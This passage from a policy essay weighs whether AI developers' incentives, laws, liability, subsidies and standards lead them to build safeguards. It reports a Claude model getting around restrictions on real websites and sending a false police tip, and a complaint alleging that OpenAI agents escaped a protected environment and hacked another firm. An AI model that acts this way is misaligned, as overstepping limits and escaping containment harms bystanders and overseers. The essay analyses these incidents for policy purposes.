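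A promise that depends on how rivals behave can also encourage restraint, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, but only if companies can see what the others are doing. That is difficult when they hide most of the relevant evidence.

### Unintended actions on outside websites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a July case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

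Anthropic called the impact minimal, yet it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The website owners were bystanders who could not have made the tests safer by changing what they bought. To protect them, Anthropic accepted less realistic tests, which a model may be more likely to recognize as tests.

Anthropic also had selfish reasons to act. It was in court against part of the federal government and was about to offer its shares to the public, so another incident on a government website would have come at a bad time. The suspension covered evaluations, which bring in no revenue. Cutting off customers' agents as well would have protected more websites but reduced sales. The response is good evidence that a developer will give something up to avoid small harms to outsiders, but it is weak evidence of how much Anthropic would give up when customers object.

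The incident also suggests that monitoring has limits, since the company whose model sent the false police report did not notice it for two months. Anthropic's figures for August include the number of actions its monitors stopped, but not the number of harmful actions they missed.

### Misuse that moves to another model

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in cyberattacks by people using AI agents between September and late November 2026. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with illicitly resold model access. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all those it had seen.

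Safety filters can displace misuse to open models. Suppose 100 attackers use a guarded model, and its developer adds a filter that stops 90 of them. If 70 of those 90 switch to an open model that is 80% as useful to them, the remaining harm equals that of 66 of the original attackers. The developer has stopped 90% of the misuse of its own product but prevented only 34% of the harm.

An attacker who buys resold access is still using the guarded model, so the filter still works, but the developer no longer knows who the customer is. Banning the account does little good if the reseller has others.

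The British report doesn't show how many attackers first tried a model with safeguards, so it can't measure displacement as the studies of car theft did. Some attackers may have chosen open models only because they were cheap. The report also concerns ordinary attacks for which a weaker model is good enough. A filter against biological weapons achieves more if open models are much less capable in that field, but only until they catch up.

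Displacement also weakens the private case for filters, because legitimate security researchers who are wrongly blocked can switch to a competitor too. The developer then loses their business on top of paying for the filter. If it blocks an attacker, it still avoids blame even when the attack succeeds elsewhere, so its private benefit remains while the benefit to society shrinks.

### Customers, contracts and staff

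Most of the evidence on whether safety conduct wins or loses business comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million when it refused the government's terms. The government told federal agencies to stop using the company's products and designated it a "supply-chain risk". Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August 2026 and called the government's actions retaliatory. In September a divided appeals court upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

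The refusal also attracted customers. Claude rose to first place among free iPhone apps in the United States when the dispute became public. But an app ranking measures only a few days of downloads, and much of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. The company grew quickly for the rest of the spring, but it was also releasing better models, so its growth doesn't show that the refusal helped its business.

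Customers seem to respond more to quality than to safety. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter of 2026, and Mowshowitz mainly blames a period when its models compared less well with OpenAI's. He doesn't mention customers leaving over safety. This is one commentator's interpretation, but it fits the survey in which businesses worried most about reliability and their own data.

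The dispute is also an unusual test because it concerned how a government could use the models, not how well Anthropic protected third parties from its products. There is no comparable record of customers moving to or from a developer because of its biological filters.

The evidence about staff is somewhat better. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the OpenAI team promised a fifth of the company's computing power, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. Such researchers are scarce, so a reputation for safety can help a company hire them.

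Employees can also press for changes that no single company wants to make alone. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the speed of automated AI development. Signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and the signatories asked the government to act rather than asking their own employers to slow down first.

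### Profit and managers' values

Managers may build safeguards because they want to protect people, because they expect a return, or because someone is pressing them to. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* explains how the reason affects what they choose. A developer that shares outsiders' concerns but faces competition, or one that gives in to well-informed employees up to some limit, will choose whatever reduces the most risk for its cost. A developer trying to satisfy regulators, the public or poorly informed staff will choose whatever satisfies them most cheaply, which may do little for safety.

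Anthropic's 2025 filters are hard to explain as a way to increase sales, because they made its product more expensive to run and slightly more annoying to use, and mostly benefited bystanders. The company measured the filters' effect and published their drawbacks, which is consistent with a real attempt to reduce risk. But it also had reasons to fear a scandal or a strict new law, and the later version shows how much it wanted to reduce those drawbacks.

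The Pentagon dispute is better evidence that values matter, because Anthropic gave up business it already had and could not have been sure of winning more. But Morningstar's analyst describes safety as central to Anthropic's brand. Giving way in public hurts a company with that reputation, so managers who cared only about profit might sometimes give up the business too.

Other choices fit commercial motives more closely. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) says that security teams using Claude found more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software, a claim that also advertises the product. Mowshowitz writes that the company's core plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it tells investors it will lose to rivals if the plan fails. Kaplan writes that AI companies "must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Those positions are compatible only if oversight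 improves as quickly as the models do, and Anthropic has said it won't stop alone if oversight falls behind.

Anthropic's managers will have unusual freedom to give up profit. The founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a special share that pays them nothing, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the directors. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he regards as a body for good governance more than for AI safety. Outside shareholders could therefore do little to stop the founders from paying for a safeguard that brought no return, or to make them pay for one.

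## Laws and incentives that would change the private share

A law can make a safeguard worth building even for managers who care only about profit. It can do this by changing any of four things:

| What changes | Typical measures |
|---|---|
| The developer's private benefit | Liability, fines, government purchasing rules that favour safer products |
| The developer's private cost | Subsidies, tax credits, shared or publicly funded research |
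| The developer's freedom to leave the feature out | Minimum standards |
| What buyers and regulators can see | Audits, ratings, incident reports |

Only the measures in the first row raise the private share directly. A subsidy lowers the share a developer needs to justify investing, and a standard makes the share irrelevant if the penalty for breaking it is large enough. Information mostly helps the other measures work, since buyers will pay more for a safer product only if they can tell that it is safer.

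### How large an incentive has to be

The feature in the first worked example costs 10 and yields 4 to its developer and 26 to everyone else, so the developer would lose 6 by building it. A subsidy of 6 would make the developer indifferent, and a larger one would make building the feature profitable. Making the developer liable for 6/26, or about 23%, of the external harm that the feature prevents would have the same effect as the subsidy of 6.

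A minimum standard needs a penalty above 6 if the regulator catches every developer that omits the feature. If it catches only half of them, the penalty has to exceed 12.

Liability is less reliable than the 23% suggests. Suppose the feature protects outsiders by cutting the chance of a disaster by one percentage point, and the disaster would cost them 2,600. The law makes the developer liable for all of it:

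| Situation | Developer's other benefit | Expected damages avoided | Does it build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can pay in full and victims can prove their case | 4 | 26 | Yes |
| It can pay only half the harm | 4 | 13 | Yes |
| Victims can prove causation only 40% of the time | 4 | 10.4 | Yes |
| Both of these problems | 4 | 5.2 | No |
| Neither problem, but the feature has only an even chance of working | 2 | 13 | Yes |
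| All three problems | 2 | 2.6 | No |

Courts could in theory multiply damages by 2.5 to make up for the cases that victims can't prove. But this would have no effect in the fourth row, where the developer already loses everything it owns whenever it loses in court.

A subsidy doesn't depend on a victim, a court or the developer's assets, but the amount needed depends on how well the feature works. If the chance of success is only one half, the developer's own expected benefit falls to 2 and the necessary subsidy rises to 8. The government may also pay developers that would have built the feature anyway. If it gives 6 to each of ten developers and five are in this group, each additional feature costs taxpayers 12.

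### Laws in California, New York and Europe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it. The law lets developers choose their safeguards, so it requires a developer to use a biological misuse filter only if its framework promises one.

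This gives developers a reason to promise less. They can also change the framework if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore allows a clause that lets a developer relax its safeguards when a rival does.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model deceiving its developer counts only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer might not have to report an agent that broke into another company's website without meeting either condition.

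New York's equivalent, the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. The 2025 version would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The legislature then replaced the whole text with one built around transparency and reporting. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

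One strong provision in New York bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). They must also pay a share of costs. But permission depends on filing a document, not on how safe the model is. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the law does not cover companies that only use or build on other developers' models.

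The European Union's AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to document them and give information to the businesses that build on them. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which normally include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also test the models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

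The EU's code of practice makes these general duties more specific. A developer that signs its safety chapter agrees to set a limit on acceptable risk in advance and not to proceed with a model that exceeds it. The developer still proposes the limit, and signing is voluntary. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

| Rule | Must the developer adopt safeguards? | Status in December 2026 |
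|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only those in its own framework | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Mainly disclosure and reporting | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for models with systemic risk, but the Act leaves the choice of method open | In force |
| EU code of practice | Yes, in more detail | Voluntary |

The fines in California and the EU differ even more than the duties. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. At Anthropic's scale, the cheaper of the two misuse filters costs roughly $60 million a year, so avoiding a single fine would not cover its cost. The EU's maximum for a general-purpose model is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $60 billion in turnover, that is $1.8 billion. A regulator would rarely impose the maximum, but even a tenth of it would exceed the cost of running the filter for a year.

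### Federal attempts to override the states

The US government has no comparable law and has spent the past year trying to limit state regulation of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the main steps. An executive order in December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's.

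None of these is a statute, and EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws. Colorado rewrote its law anyway in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's AI company. It isn't clear how much the suits influenced the rewrite. The new version shifts from requiring precautions to requiring notices to the public, and EPIC says it drops many testing and safety requirements.

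The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the bill would require transparency and incident reports, license independent organisations to check the largest developers, and set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A violation that lasted a year could cost up to $365 million, enough to influence a developer's decisions.

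In exchange, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave generally applicable law alone, so ordinary liability claims should survive. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the limits on states and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. In November Trahan called for a version that would make the federal rules a minimum and let stricter state laws stand. Democrats take control of the House in January.

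A federal law could also leave developers with weaker duties than before if it restricts the states before the federal system is ready. An earlier draft, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with state laws, would have restricted the states for three years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that such limits could take effect at once, while the evaluation methods and certified assessors the federal system needs would take years to develop.

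### The case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues that American law should treat frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, which would make developers strictly liable.

His main reason for preferring strict liability to negligence is that a negligence case usually depends on a specific precaution that the developer should have taken. If nobody has invented a reliable safeguard against some danger, a developer isn't negligent for lacking it. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to invent one, or to delay the model until somebody does. That seems right for AI, because so many important safeguards don't exist yet. A 2025 Rhode Island bill applied strict liability to injuries to people who weren't users of the model, the group that buyers give developers the least reason to protect.

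A new EU product liability directive, which member countries must apply from 9 December 2026, will make it easier to bring some claims over software, including AI. An injured person can sue even if they never bought the product, and a court can presume that a defect caused the harm when the technology makes the link excessively difficult to prove. The directive applies only to defective products, and it covers injuries and damage to personal property, but not to property used only for business.

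Neither approach works for losses that are too large for the developer to pay. Weil proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse, as he and his colleagues also did in their work on insurance. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $10 million accident, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a similar accident that does $5 trillion of damage. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $50 million. To make the developer pay for that expected loss, a court would have to award $50 million divided by 1%, or $5 billion, in punitive damages after the smaller accident.

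That is 500 times the actual harm. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court wrote that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. At that limit, the award would be $90 million, and the developer would bear less than 2% of the expected catastrophic loss. This limit is a more serious problem for Weil's proposal than the difficulty of estimating the odds, because even a court that estimated them perfectly might not be allowed to award the full amount.

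### The case for paying developers

Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, argues for rewards instead of penalties. He proposes a tax credit for safety research, a credit for customers who buy certified AI services, advantages in government purchasing, and prizes such as a presidential medal. He doesn't think developers lack money, but a credit would affect which project gets the next team of engineers or cluster of chips.

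In the square-root example, a developer that captures a quarter of the benefit spends 6.25, when the best amount for society is 100. A credit that refunds half of the developer's spending raises that spending to 25 and society's net gain from about 44 to 75. The government pays 12.5, of which only about 3 refunds money the developer would have spent anyway. A 75% credit would raise spending to 100.

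Those results assume that the government can recognise safety spending. Arbel calls the difficulty of doing so the most serious objection to his proposal, since many safety tests mostly measure how capable a model is. He replies that developers already have every incentive to improve capabilities, so it would be irrational for them to design elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy. But a company could claim more of the subsidy without an elaborate scheme, by leaving its research unchanged and describing more of it as safety work. With a 50% credit, relabelling $200 million of existing research would bring in $100 million without improving safety. Arbel would rely on audits to prevent this, but the auditors would also have to decide what counts as safety work.

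Arbel's precedents are also less encouraging than they look. Hundreds of new drugs for rare diseases followed the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave companies a tax credit for testing them. But the Act also gave each drug seven years without a direct competitor, so the credit was not the only incentive. He reports that firms in a federal workplace-safety recognition programme have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages, but safe firms are the most likely to join. Volvo's three-point seat belt, his opening example, protected Volvo's own customers, which gave the company much more to advertise than a misuse filter gives an AI developer.

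The credit for customers would be expensive. At the 10% rate Arbel suggests as an illustration, it would cost about $1.7 billion on Anthropic's revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, if every sale qualified. The misuse filter costs about $15 million a quarter. The credit could also encourage other safeguards, but it would be a very expensive way to get a filter that a standard could require.

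Subsidies make more sense for work that helps every developer. A developer that pays for a better test gets only part of the benefit, and no court will hold it liable for failing to invent one. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model an economy in which AI agents can do far more than people have the capacity to check. Firms gain from deploying unchecked agents while others share the risk. Catalini, Hui and Wu recommend liability that covers extreme losses, and they want governments to treat the means of checking AI systems as a public good.

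In April 2026, Arbel saw little support in Washington for mandates. The November elections have weakened that part of his argument. His proposals could still be useful alongside mandates, as he intended, because the research they fund could show regulators what to require.

### The case for minimum standards

Regulators can enforce a safety standard before anyone is harmed and without proving what caused a harm. They can also use it to stop a developer that couldn't pay for the harm it might cause. The standard applies to rivals too, so a developer doesn't lose business to them by being careful. This is a considerable advantage when customers dislike a safeguard that mainly protects other people.

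The best objection to mandatory standards is that nobody knows what to require. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are no accepted measures yet of loss of control or of AI systems improving themselves. A regulator that acts too early may make developers spend money on the wrong thing. In the example above, a feature with less than a one in three chance of working isn't worth its cost, but a standard that required it would force every developer to build it. The American braking standard has a milder form of this problem. Cars struggle to pass its tests, so the government has proposed allowing more time.

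This objection is strong for misaligned models and weaker for some other risks. Anthropic has published what its misuse filter costs to run, how many harmless requests it refuses and how often attackers got past an early version. Limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold a model's weights is ordinary security engineering. A law could set a required level of protection in these areas and let developers choose how to reach it. For dangers that nobody can measure well, it could require only testing and reporting, then add requirements as measurement improves.

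### The November lawsuit

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofit groups asked a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the AI developers it names break California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems. It relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It also alleges that in July hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a protected environment and hacked into another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice.

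That law lets private groups ask for an order to stop a practice, but not for damages. The suit would therefore stop developers from proceeding, much as a very strict standard would, rather than make them pay for harm to outsiders. A judge would have to decide which models were too advanced. A victory would bind only these companies, so some of the work could move to others.

The groups must first show that they have lost money or property themselves, and they claim that they had to divert resources from other work. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this claim might succeed. It may be harder to persuade a judge to halt an industry over disasters that haven't happened. In September, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon* had already reported lawyers' doubts about such cases. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic,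 Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), no court had ruled and no defendant had responded by 13 November.

Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California have also sued four of the same companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, accusing them of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to pace development. Whatever its merits, such a suit raises the private cost of the cooperation recommended in some work on racing models. A law that set a common pace would avoid this problem because developers would not need to agree on one among themselves.

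### The Paris Call

Three days before the nonprofits sued, governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a version published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and leaves out the company Sakana AI.

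The developers' firmest promise is to have mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. They also agree to disclose known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves a developer free to decide that an evaluation isn't appropriate. They commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this adds little in a country without such standards.

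Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is weak. It contains no shared limit on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. There is no penalty for breaking it, so a signatory risks only its reputation. The governments also recognised a need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage. If that leads to legislation, it could eventually change developers' incentives more than any of the companies' promises.

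### Which measure fits which safeguard

The right measure depends largely on whether anyone can identify the victim and trace the harm:

| Safeguard | Most suitable measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Contracts and product liability | Customers suffer the failures and already pay to avoid them |
| Resistance to hidden instructions | Ratings based on common tests | Buyers care but can't compare products themselves |
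| Self-harm safeguards | Liability and incident reports | Families can sue, and conversation records show what the model wrote |
| Monitoring of agents | Strict liability and incident reports | Victims are often identifiable, and logs can show which agent acted |
| Protection of weights | Minimum standard | A thief could cause more harm than the developer could pay for |
| Biological misuse filters | Minimum standard with outside testing | Customers gain little, and the harm may be enormous and hard to trace |
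| Published safety research | Subsidies and prizes | Rivals share the benefit, and there is no accident to attach liability to |

Liability might improve the monitoring of agents while doing almost nothing for biological filters. When an agent breaks into a company's servers, the company knows it was attacked, the developer probably has a record of what the agent did, and the damage is usually small enough for the developer to pay for. But an attacker who used a chatbot to help make a pathogen might have used several models and a library, and no developer could compensate the victims of a pandemic.

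Incident reports would support several of these measures. When an agent escapes, victims can use the report as evidence, regulators can learn which safeguard failed, and other developers can fix the same fault. But developers will be less willing to report near misses if every report leads to a lawsuit. A law could keep reports of harmless incidents confidential while requiring developers to notify anyone they had harmed.

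### Small developers and foreign ones

Much of the cost of complying with a law is the same for a large company as for a small one. If the paperwork costs $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million, but less than 0.01% for one that takes in $60 billion. Strict rules can therefore protect incumbents, which is one reason California and New York use a revenue threshold.

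Preventing misuse looks like a weakest-link problem, so if the law exempts small developers, an attacker may simply choose one of their models. A fixed computing threshold of 10^26 operations will also miss more dangerous models as developers learn to train equally capable ones with fewer operations. The European Commission can add models below its own threshold to the systemic-risk category.

New York's law and the EU's both apply to models offered in their territory, wherever the developer is based, so a developer that wants American and European customers can't easily avoid them by moving abroad. But it could train a model and use it internally in another country, and release it in Europe late or never. A foreign company that gives its weights away is even harder to regulate, because it may have no local assets for a court to seize and can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.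 Arbel thinks a credit for buyers would influence foreign developers, as American energy-efficiency rules influenced foreign appliance manufacturers. The credit might influence companies that want to sell to American businesses, but it wouldn't steer criminals away from unguarded models.

### Safeguards for show

Any rule that rewards visible safety gives developers a reason to choose measures for how they look. A developer might write a long safety framework, pass an easy test and hire a lenient auditor. Using AI to check AI could add to the problem. Catalini and colleagues warn that it produces false confidence when both systems have the same blind spots.

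Who pays an auditor measurably affects the audit. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with polluting factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors in that group were about 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the factories reduced their pollution.

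Measuring smoke is much easier than testing whether a model would help an attacker, so the same reform might achieve less with AI. It would still cost little to add to the FRONTIER Act's system of licensed checkers, and a developer that can't choose its auditor has less to gain from a safeguard that looks effective but isn't.
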